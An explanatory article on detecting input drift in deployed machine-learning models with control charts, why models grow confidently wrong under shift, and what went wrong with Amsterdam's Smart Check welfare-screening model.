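# Detecting input drift in deployed machine-learning models, and the risk of confident errors in public decisions

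## What input drift is and how process control approaches it

Input drift is a change over time, from any cause, in the distribution of inputs to a deployed machine-learning model. Such a model learns from past cases how to predict an outcome in new ones, and its predictions are most trustworthy when the new cases resemble the old. When they no longer do, the model still returns predictions in the same format, and the output may show no sign of the problem. One way to detect drift is statistical process control, which factories have used since the 1920s to tell when a production line has changed. Someone plots a quantity over time and investigates when it leaves its expected range.

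A hypothetical benefits office receives 200 applications a day. Its model gives each one a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the application is incorrect and would lead the office to pay too much. Applications with high scores go to an investigator. One of the model's input variables, or features, is declared monthly income. In the reference data, the past applications that define normal inputs for this office, declared monthly income has a mean of 1,400 euros and a standard deviation of 400 euros.

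### What validation establishes

Before launch, the office validates the model by having its developers score held-back past applications with known outcomes and count the errors. The developers also check calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the applications scored 0.8 should turn out to be incorrect.

Both results are averages over the held-back applications, so they depend on the mix of applicants. Suppose the model is wrong about 20% of applicants with incomes under 1,000 euros and 5% of everyone else, and that 16% of applicants are in the poorer group. The overall error rate is then 7.4%. If the poorer group doubles to 32% of applicants, the error rate rises to 9.8%, even though the model is unchanged and exactly as accurate as before within each group.

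Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that a hospital model that relies on correlations works well while patients resemble those in the training data, but may fail in another year or another hospital. They cite a model that predicted which emergency patients were at high risk of admission. It lost accuracy when COVID-19 spread because the disease affected inputs such as respiratory rate and how patients arrived.

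Validation can also mislead from the first day if the held-back cases share a flaw with the training cases. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022), in *DC-Check*, describe how researchers early in the pandemic built models to detect COVID-19 in chest scans, using a control group from a widely used dataset of children's scans. The models had learned to tell adults from children, so their good results were no evidence that they could detect the disease.

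### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the features of an application and Y for its outcome, correct or incorrect. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

P(X) describes who applies. P(Y|X) describes how often applications with given features turn out to be incorrect, which is what the model is trained to estimate. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use, and sorts cases by which factor has changed.

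In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a factory might close and more people with low incomes apply, but applicants with any given income and household make mistakes as often as before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. This would happen if Parliament decided that a partner's income counts towards the limit, because forms that would have been correct last year would now be incorrect.

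Base-rate shift needs the other way of factoring the same distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

Here P(Y) is the share of applications that are incorrect, and P(X|Y) describes what correct and incorrect applications look like. In base-rate shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an information campaign might reduce the share of incorrect applications without changing what incorrect applications look like. Many authors call this label shift or prior probability shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as a medical example.

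The categories overlap because a base-rate shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well, which directly worsens calibration. Suppose the campaign cuts the share of incorrect applications from 20% to 10%. The overall odds that an application is incorrect fall from 1:4 to 1:9, and by Bayes' rule the odds for every set of features shrink by the same factor, 4/9. If the model was perfectly calibrated before the campaign, the odds for applications scored 0.8 fall from 4:1 to 16:9, a probability of 0.64. The model still gives these applications a score of 0.8, although more than a third of the applicants have made no mistake.

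Authors also define these terms differently, so it helps to check each one's definitions when reading further. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that they contradict one another, with one even describing a change in P(Y|X). Their own definition of concept shift, for problems in which the features determine the outcome, requires P(X) to stay the same. They set aside cases where both change, which they considered rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Such cases may not be rare for a benefits office, where a new entitlement rule can attract new applicants and change which forms are correct in the same week. It is more practical to use "concept shift" for any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

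### Why agencies watch inputs, and what they miss

To check P(Y|X) directly, the office would need ground-truth labels, the true outcomes of its cases, and these come late. If an investigation takes three months, the office scores some 12,000 further applications before it learns the true outcomes of today's. Labels also take investigators' time, and they exist only for the people the office chose to investigate. Dolin and colleagues report similar problems in medicine, where true outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Features, however, are available for all 200 applicants on the day they apply. Feng and colleagues see this as a major advantage of charts that track inputs, because a hospital can run them even when outcomes are hard to measure.

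Input monitoring cannot detect a change that affects only P(Y|X). When the rule about partners' incomes takes effect, the same kinds of people may send in the same kinds of forms, with an average income still at 1,400 euros, while the scores become wrong. Moreno-Torres and colleagues constructed an artificial example with a single feature. At first the outcome occurs mostly in cases where the feature is above zero, and later mostly in cases within a band around zero. The distribution of the feature never changes, so no statistic computed from that feature could separate the two periods. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) accordingly treats the relation between variables as something to monitor alongside the variables themselves.

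A change in the inputs does not by itself show which kind of shift caused it. Suppose incorrect applications declare 1,000 euros on average and correct ones 1,500. With 20% incorrect, the overall mean is 1,400. If the campaign halves the share of incorrect applications, the mean rises to 1,450. A covariate shift, such as one following a general rise in wages, could produce the same figure. Looking at the whole distribution instead of the mean may not settle the question. Tasche (2023) describes the general problem: if two joint distributions have the same distribution of features, an analyst cannot use data on the features to tell them apart. Estimating the number of incorrect applications from the inputs therefore requires an added assumption, commonly one about what causes what.

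### Common causes and special causes

Inputs vary from day to day even when nothing unusual has happened, so the office needs a rule for deciding which variation deserves attention. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories faced this problem with telephone equipment. According to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), he issued a memorandum on 16 May 1924 with a sketch of a modern control chart. A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that it should rarely cross while the process is stable.

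Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, begins with the example of a person writing the letter *a* many times. No two letters come out alike, because the paper, the pencil and the surroundings all vary a little. Yet one person's letters stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from someone else's. Shewhart called a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows a prediction, within limits, of how it will vary. He attributed the variation that remains to chance causes, and called the causes that a manufacturer can find and eliminate assignable causes. Today the usual terms are common causes and special causes, which the American statistician W. Edwards Deming used. In the benefits office, common-cause variation comes from who happens to apply on a given day. A redesigned web form that leads people to enter their yearly income in the monthly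 box is a special cause.

Shewhart's own figures show how hard it is to tell chance variation from a real change by eye. In May, 15 of 498 inspected items of one type of apparatus were defective. In February, 3 of 99 items of another type were defective. Both rates were 3.0%, but his limits flagged only the first, because three defective items in a sample of 99 could easily occur by chance.

In *Statisticians Report to Management 1972*, Deming wrote that simple charts show an operator when to act and when to leave the work alone. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* assigns common causes to the system, which only management can change, and calls it demoralizing and costly to confront a worker with a defective item when the work is in statistical control. The office would make an equivalent mistake if it investigated why average declared income came out at 1,370 euros one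 day, since it would probably find nothing. To reduce errors on ordinary days, the office needs a better model or a clearer form.

Feng and colleagues apply the distinction to deployed models. A model that forecasts blood pressure will always be slightly off, and this common-cause error is acceptable while it stays within the manufacturer's specification, such as within 5 mmHg in 95% of cases. New hospital guidelines for treating low blood pressure would be a special cause, because they change how a patient's later blood pressure relates to their medication history.

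Process control also separates isolated special causes from sustained ones. An application that declares a monthly income of 90,000 euros is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike anything in the reference data, and a check on that form can catch it. Sustained drift may include no unusual cases. If average income falls from 1,400 to 1,300 euros, each form still looks familiar, and the change is visible only when forms are compared over time.

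Shewhart thought his limits had to be justified by how they worked in the factory, not by "a fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems". His evidence came from about thirty items that the telephone industry made in very large numbers. As engineers found and removed the causes behind the months that fell outside the limits, the proportion under control rose from 68% in 1923–24 to 84% by late 1926, and the defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%.

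There is little evidence of that sort so far for monitoring machine-learning models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live production. Methods that work in a factory also won't necessarily work elsewhere. As Feng and colleagues point out, manufacturing data are much more uniform than hospital data, and manufacturers have far more control over how they collect them. A benefits office is probably more like a hospital than a factory in these respects.

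### Setting limits and then watching

Process control works in two phases. In Phase I, as NIST describes it, the analyst computes limits from historical data, investigates the points that fall outside them, discards some where appropriate and computes the limits again. The office might use several months of applications and drop the week when the web form was faulty. In Phase II, the office plots each new day against the limits from Phase I. Changing the limits often would undermine this comparison of the present with the past. *VSCOUT* (2026) notes that some recent research makes the two phases less distinct, but describes the two-stage structure as still standard.

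Choosing the Phase I period requires more care for a model than for a machine. If the applications from those months already differ from the ones on which the developers validated the model, the chart can run for years without an alarm even though the validation result no longer applies. NIST uses "in control" to mean only that the process is predictable, so a model that made many errors in Phase I can go on making them with every point inside the limits.

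Any limits will sometimes produce a false alarm, and any chart takes time to detect a real shift. The average run length, which is the average number of periods until the chart raises an alarm, measures both. Analysts compute it once assuming nothing has changed and again for a shift of a given size. If each point has a probability p of falling outside the limits, independently of the others, the average run length is 1/p. With normally distributed data and limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, p is 0.0027 while the process is stable, which gives one false alarm in about 370 points. For a chart with one point per working day, that is roughly one every year and a half.

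After a shift of one standard deviation, p rises to about 0.023, and the average wait is 44 points. This is the standard deviation of the plotted figure, which is only about 28 euros for the average income of 200 applicants. So if average declared income fell by 28 euros and stayed there, this simple chart would take 44 working days on average to raise an alarm, and the office would score 8,800 applications in the meantime. The chart would detect a shift twice as large in about six days on average.

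## Why a model can be confident and wrong after its inputs shift

A model's score is the output of a fitted function for one input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs agree with known outcomes, which gives some reason to trust its scores for inputs similar to the training cases. But the function also produces scores for inputs unlike any training case, and those scores look the same as any others.

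Suppose the benefits office's model uses only declared monthly income:

log-odds = −4.8 + 0.002 × income.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that an application is incorrect, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The positive coefficient means that errors become more common as income rises, perhaps because applicants near the income limit have more complicated finances. (The earlier example of the information campaign assumed the opposite.) An applicant who declares 1,400 euros has log-odds of −2.0 and a score of 0.12.

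The office then introduces a web form that asks for quarterly income and stores the answer in the monthly field. The model now receives 4,200 for the same applicant, so the log-odds become 3.6 and the score 0.97. If the earlier score was accurate, the chance of an error is still 12%. In the terms of the previous section, both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, because a recorded income of 4,200 now belongs to someone who earns 1,400 a month.

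Validation gave almost no evidence about scores this high. If incomes are roughly normal, with a mean of 1,400 euros and a standard deviation of 400, about 95% of them lie between 600 and 2,200 euros, where scores run from 0.03 to 0.40. Only incomes above 2,400 euros score over 0.5, and about one of the 200 daily applications has an income that high. The developers could therefore check a score of 0.12 against many outcomes, but had almost no cases with a score of 0.97. With the new form, about 187 of the 200 applications score over 0.5.

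Researchers often separate two kinds of uncertainty, which *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) describes as aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the process itself, because some people with a given income make mistakes and others don't. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. A score of 0.5 expresses aleatoric uncertainty, since it means that about half of such applications are expected to be incorrect. For an income of 4,200, nobody may know how likely a mistake is, and no score between 0 and 1 can express that.

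### Linear models and decision trees

The office's model is linear in the log-odds, so it applies the same slope to any amount, however large or small. Every extra 1,000 euros multiplies the odds of an error by about 7.4. The training data support that slope only between roughly 600 and 2,200 euros. Outside this range the slope is an assumption, but the model still applies it, so going from 1,400 to 4,200 euros multiplies the odds by 270. If the coefficient had been negative, the same form error would have pushed the scores towards 0, and the office would have confidently cleared almost everyone.

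A statistician can put an interval around the fitted line that gets wider farther from the data. This helps a little, but calculating the interval requires assuming that the relationship stays linear beyond the data.

Decision trees, by contrast, sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds 2,000 euros, until each case reaches an endpoint called a leaf. A case's score is the share of training cases in its leaf that were incorrect. If one leaf holds everyone above 2,000 euros, and 40% of its training applications were incorrect, the tree returns 0.40 for incomes of 2,100, 4,200 and 90,000 euros. Programs such as XGBoost add up the outputs of many trees, but each tree's output is constant beyond its last split, so the sum is constant too.

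A tree can't become more confident outside the training data than it was at the edge, which limits the damage in one respect, but its score at the edge may already be extreme. If the outermost leaf held six training cases and all six were incorrect, an unadjusted tree would return 1.0 for every income beyond it. The form error would also send about 97% of applicants into the leaf above 2,000 euros, where they would all get the same score, whereas the linear model would still keep them in order.

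### Why ReLU networks can approach certainty

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. One common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is a linear formula. These patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

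Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if all the features of almost any input x are multiplied by a number α, a ReLU network's probability for one of the classes approaches 1 as α grows. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical coefficients within any of the network's linear regions, a condition they consider very weak for a normally trained network. The exceptions are a set of inputs with zero volume, for which two classes tie.

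The proof has two steps. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it, and there are only finitely many of them. So from some value of α onwards the input stays in a single region. In that region the raw output for class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k holds the coefficients for that class and a_k is a constant. The network converts raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives

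P(class k) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[α(v_j − v_k)·x + a_j − a_k]),

with the sum running over all the other classes j. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Every exponent then falls without limit as α grows, the sum goes to zero and the probability goes to 1.

The office's model is a very small example of this. The new form multiplies income by three, so α = 3, and for the applicant who earns 1,400 euros the log-odds are 2.8α − 4.8. The score is 0.12 at α = 1, about 0.5 at α = 1.7, 0.97 at α = 3 and 0.9999 at α = 5. The model is least certain near α = 1.7, but by α = 3 it is more confident than it was at α = 1.

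The theorem describes a limit, but not how far an input must be scaled before a network gets near it. Hein and colleagues measured this by scaling up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, but 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values can't, so it doesn't strictly apply to real images. It is more relevant to an income field, unless the form rejects large amounts.

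A form error usually affects one feature, but this theorem applies when all features are scaled together. Ulmer and Cinà also proved a version in which only one feature grows. Its conditions are somewhat stronger. In the region where the input ends up, every feature must affect the raw output for every class, and the growing feature must affect each class by a different amount. If income had no effect in that region, the network would behave more like a tree and return a constant as income grew. In one of their artificial examples, only about 6.3% of the plotted points had a coefficient of zero. Their argument doesn't cover categorical features such as household type, which can't be scaled.

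Recalibrating the model after training doesn't remove the problem. The most popular method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by a constant T, which the developers choose using held-out cases. With T = 2, the office's applicant at 4,200 would score 0.86 instead of 0.97, but a larger input would bring the score back up.

Not all networks are highly confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also showed that networks built from radial basis functions, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training cases, give all classes nearly equal probability far away. With such a network, the office would see a score near 0.5. That score would reflect the model's uncertainty better than 0.97, but it is still four times the applicant's real risk, so the office would need a separate rule for such cases.

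For ReLU networks, the same paper tested adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them. The strongest version cut average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, without reducing its accuracy. Confidence on photographs from a related collection with different classes stayed at 0.764. The training therefore helped with noise but not with plausible-looking inputs, which are probably the more common problem in an office. Scaling up the noise could still produce near-certainty, though the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

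### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Scores can also become wrong even when every applicant falls well within the range of the reference data, as happened after the information campaign. Base-rate shift is the only kind of shift with a simple, exact correction.

Let π be the old share of incorrect applications, π′ the new share, and s the model's score for an applicant with features X. If the model was calibrated for every set of features, Bayes' rule gives

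s/(1 − s) = π/(1 − π) × P(X|incorrect)/P(X|correct).

A base-rate shift leaves P(X|incorrect) and P(X|correct) as they were, so the correct new score s′ satisfies

s′/(1 − s′) = π′/(1 − π′) × P(X|incorrect)/P(X|correct).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the ratio, which the office doesn't know:

s′/(1 − s′) = w × s/(1 − s), where w = π′(1 − π) / [π(1 − π′)].

Solving for the new score gives

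s′ = ws / (ws + 1 − s).

In the campaign example w was 4/9, which turned a score of 0.8 into 0.64. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the constant ln w to every applicant's score, so it never changes their order. An office that investigates the 20 highest scores each day would therefore pick the same 20 people, but an office that investigates everyone above 0.7 would no longer investigate someone whose original score was 0.8.

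The office also has to know π′, and the average score is a poor guide to it. Suppose incorrect applications score 0.40 on average and correct ones 0.15. When 20% are incorrect, the overall average is 0.20, which matches the true share. If the share of incorrect applications halves to 10%, the average only falls to 0.175, because the scores still have the old base rate built into them. *AdapTable* (2024) reports the same bias on shifted tabular data, where a model's predicted mix of outcomes often stayed close to the mix in its training data. In this example, the office can recover the correct 10% by solving 0.40π′ + 0.15(1 − π′) = 0.175, but only if it is justified in assuming that nothing except the base rate has changed. Tasche's result implies that the features alone can't establish that.

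Base rates may rarely change alone. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which compares models on public datasets, found that models lost more performance where the mix of outcomes had changed more. Methods designed for base-rate shift did not remove this pattern. A plausible explanation is that the mix of outcomes changed along with other things that those methods assume stay fixed.

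The formula would not repair the quarterly-income error. That error adds 0.004 times an applicant's true monthly income to the log-odds, which is 2.4 for someone who earns 600 euros a month and 8.8 for someone who earns 2,200, so no single constant can correct both.

### Experiments on calibration under shift

Most measurements of how input shift affects calibration come from image models. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group. An error of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

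In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the study that later work usually builds on, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on images, text and online advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered inputs. They altered two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. The advertising task used 13 numerical and 26 categorical features to predict whether someone would click on an ad. For this task, they replaced category values at random with a set probability.

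The study compared an ordinary network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many runs), and an ensemble (the average of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points). The median calibration errors across the shifted test sets were as follows.

| Data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
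|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet images | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Ad clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

On the images, every method helped at the median, but temperature scaling helped less as the shift grew. On the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 test sets, its calibration error was at least 0.180, compared with at least 0.110 for the ensemble. According to the paper's introduction, calibration fitted on unshifted data can fail under even a mild shift, but the conclusions describe temperature scaling as good for small shifts and much worse than the alternatives for large ones.

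The results are less encouraging on the advertising data, which are the closest of these to a benefits office's data. Temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse. At the median, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although it had a better Brier score. That score averages the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes, so it also rewards accuracy. The experiment altered only categorical inputs, so it did not test anything like a tripled income.

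### Whether newer models do better

The results for image models have changed since then. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that calibration still got worse under shift, but more slowly in some recent designs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the older models' calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the recent models' error fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

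The recent models were underconfident on ordinary images, meaning their accuracy was higher than their average confidence. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models, so it offset part of the recent models' underconfidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident on average and right 90% of the time. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 80% and leaves its confidence unchanged, its average confidence now matches its accuracy, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

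Correcting a model's underconfidence before its inputs shift can therefore make its calibration worse afterward. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the calibration error of one recent model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary images. But under the two strongest levels of corruption, every recalibration method they tried left another recent model, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without recalibration.

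Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off in eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on unshifted data. An office that expects its inputs to stay stable most of the time would then have worse calibration on most days. Models that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and ensembles helped further. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, still treat overconfidence in image models as an open problem and propose a new training method for it.

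There is no good evidence that the improvement carries over to tabular data. Hekler and colleagues tested none, and the advantage did not hold even for medical images. When they adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error for all the models, including the recent designs. They attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar images, and a benefits office has no equivalent stock of other people's applications.

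The direct evidence on tabular data is mixed. *AdapTable* tested four neural network designs on five shifted datasets. All four were overconfident on the datasets about voting and hospital readmission, but underconfident on those about credit, lead exposure in children and diabetes. So an office can't assume that a shift will make its model overconfident, or lower every high score by a standard amount.

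Tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, are the nearest counterparts to large pretrained image models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three shifted datasets and reported losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, although their breakdown by type of training data also includes a few slight gains. For the office, ROC-AUC would be the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect application scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. If the new form triples every income, the office's linear model keeps its applicants in the same order, so its ROC-AUC doesn't change even though typical scores rise from 0.12 to 0.97.

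A theoretical result for a different kind of model suggests why a shift can cause either overconfidence or underconfidence. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) studied networks that classify the members of a linked structure, such as a social network. In a simplified version, a prediction with stated log-odds t has true log-odds κt, where κ depends on how the links and features have changed. The model is overconfident when κ is below 1 and underconfident when it is above 1. With κ = 0.5, for example, a stated confidence of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.75. Multiplying the stated log-odds by κ would correct this exactly, but κ depends on accuracy after the shift, which Bahi could not reliably estimate on five real datasets without new labels.

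### What ensembles and conformal prediction assume

An ensemble also shows the office how much its members disagree. That is useful if they agree where there were training cases and disagree where there weren't, but models of the same type, trained on the same data, may agree in both places. Suppose the office fits several linear models that all give log-odds of −2 at 1,400 euros but have slopes between 0.0018 and 0.0022. At 4,200 euros their scores run from 0.95 to 0.98, and all of them are wrong because every model assumes a straight line.

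Ulmer and Cinà proved a related result for ensembles of ReLU networks and for dropout. If every feature affects every class in the outer regions, four common measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values as one feature grows, so uncertainty does not keep rising as an applicant becomes more unusual. The fixed values need not be low. In their artificial examples, an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members had fewer large areas of constant certainty. This benefit comes from the members' diversity, which is hard to verify where there are no data.

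In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used medical records to test whether a range of uncertainty methods could identify patients from groups unlike those in the training data. Almost none did so convincingly. This is compatible with the better results for ensembles on images, because those results measure average calibration over thousands of altered images. A method can improve that average without identifying a single applicant whose input is unlike all the others.

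Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes instead of a single probability. To build 90% sets, the office takes held-out applications with known outcomes and records the probability the model gave to each true outcome. It then finds a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities exceed. For a new applicant, the set contains every outcome whose probability is above the cutoff. With a small adjustment for the number of held-out cases, the sets will contain the true outcome for at least 90% of applicants on average, however poor the model is.

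The guarantee depends on exchangeability, as Bahi notes in discussing a version for graphs. Exchangeability means that the held-out cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so the new case is no more likely than any other to fall in the worst 10%. A new form breaks this assumption because every application on it comes after all the held-out cases and looks different from them.

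In the office's example, with normally distributed incomes, the cutoff is about 0.26. An applicant at 1,400 euros gets the set {correct}, since "incorrect" has a probability of only 0.12. After the form changes, the same applicant gets {incorrect}, with no sign of doubt. Across all applicants, the share of sets that contain the true outcome falls from 90% to about 28%.

Even before the change, the 90% was an average. The sets included the true label for practically all correct applications but for fewer than a third of the incorrect ones. After a pure covariate shift, the office can restore the average guarantee by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new applicants. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed, as well as enough similar cases to reweight, and there are none at 4,200 euros. The office would do better to track incomes on a control chart, which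 can show very quickly that they have tripled.

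## Public-sector models that met data unlike their development data

The benefits office and its faulty form are invented, but public agencies have run models on cases unlike those their developers used. Sometimes the cases changed after launch, which is drift. Sometimes the development data never resembled the agency's cases. Some models also work badly even on data like their development data. Control charts can catch drift, but they help much less with a model that was unsuitable from the start.

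### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to the investigations department. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists the model's code, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' data, so the city ran the journalists' tests on that data itself.

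Smart Check calculated a score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and whether they had received benefits before, and sent everyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city had already singled out the people in this data for investigation, and more than 50% of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

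The developers first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. If 60% of the non-Western training cases and 45% of the Western ones were investigation worthy, for example, suitable weights could bring both shares to 50%. Features that stand in for nationality then become less useful to the model. In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly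 flagged almost equal shares of the two groups.

Lighthouse Reports wrote that the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city gave the dates as April to July in its public description of the model, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register. The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and they were about as likely as before to find a problem. The bias also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In late November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project.

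### What a score of 0.56 meant

The formula for correcting a score after a base-rate shift, derived in the previous section, gives a sense of how much the unusual training mix could matter. Take 50% as the old base rate and 7% as the new one. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The correction multiplies these by

w = (0.07 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.93) ≈ 0.075,

which gives odds of 0.096 and a probability of about 9%. So an applicant exactly at the threshold, whom the model scored as more likely than not to deserve investigation, would have had about a one in eleven chance of deserving it. To flag only people with a true probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

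This calculation assumes that 0.56 was a calibrated probability in the training data, which it may not have been. It also assumes that 7% is the true share of applications worth investigating, when it is only the share that caseworkers flagged. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the journalists that more than half of investigations of applications find no evidence of wrongdoing, which would make the true share lower. But caseworkers must also miss some problems, which would make it higher. A score of 0.56 would mean about a 4% chance that an application is worth investigating if the true share were 3.5%, and about a 24% chance if it were 20%.

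The formula also assumes that the two datasets differ only in their base rate. That is hard to believe, because the correct applications in the training data had all looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate, whereas most correct applications never look suspicious.

The error rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data behind those figures were investigation worthy. The model flagged 44% of these and 26% of the rest, so 40% of its flags were wrong. If only 70 of 1,000 applicants were investigation worthy, the same two rates would lead the model to flag 31 of the 70 and 240 of the other 930. That is 271 people, nearly four times as many as a process that flags 7% of applicants, and 89% of the flags would be wrong.

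The share of the pilot's investigations that found something probably didn't fall as low as 11%. Bodaar's remark suggests that caseworkers' investigations found something in a little under half of cases, and the city reported hardly any change. Perhaps ordinary correct applications were easier to recognise than the suspicious-looking ones in the training data, or the true share was well above 7%. The pilot also used the reweighted model, which had different error rates. The base-rate calculation explains why the number of investigations could rise, but it is not an estimate of what happened.

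### Why the cause remains unclear

Lighthouse Reports call the decline in performance "difficult to attribute". They think that the threshold was too low, because wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases, and that the city could easily have raised it. They found the reversed bias harder to explain.

One possibility is that the applicants changed. The city measured fairness by the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged for investigation. This share equals the model's false positive rate (the chance of flagging someone who doesn't deserve investigation) multiplied by the proportion of the group who don't deserve it. Suppose the false positive rate is 20% for both men and women, and half of each group deserves investigation. The false positive share is then 10% for both. If the proportion of women who deserve investigation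 falls to 30%, their false positive share rises to 14%, while the men's stays at 10%. By the city's measure, the model has become biased against women, even though a woman with a correct application is just as likely to be flagged as before.

The investigators may also have judged applications differently once applicants stood to lose money, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Chance may have contributed too. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance in nearly one pilot out of five. If the model wrongly flagged 20%, such a gap would arise in about one pilot out of twenty.

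The design of the pilot made these explanations harder to separate. Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city had no caseworker results from the same months to compare with the model's. If caseworkers had kept screening a random half of the applications, the city could have seen whether their results changed as well. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it reran parts of its analysis for the journalists.

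Drift is therefore possible, but the difference between 50% and 7% existed before launch and came from how the developers chose their data. A control chart with limits based on the first weeks of the pilot would not have flagged the mismatch, because it was already present in those weeks. Comparing the training data with the first incoming applications could have exposed it within days, provided it showed up in the features. The city promised in the register to monitor the model closely, but neither its entry nor Lighthouse Reports' analysis includes charts of the 15 features over time. The entry, last edited in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

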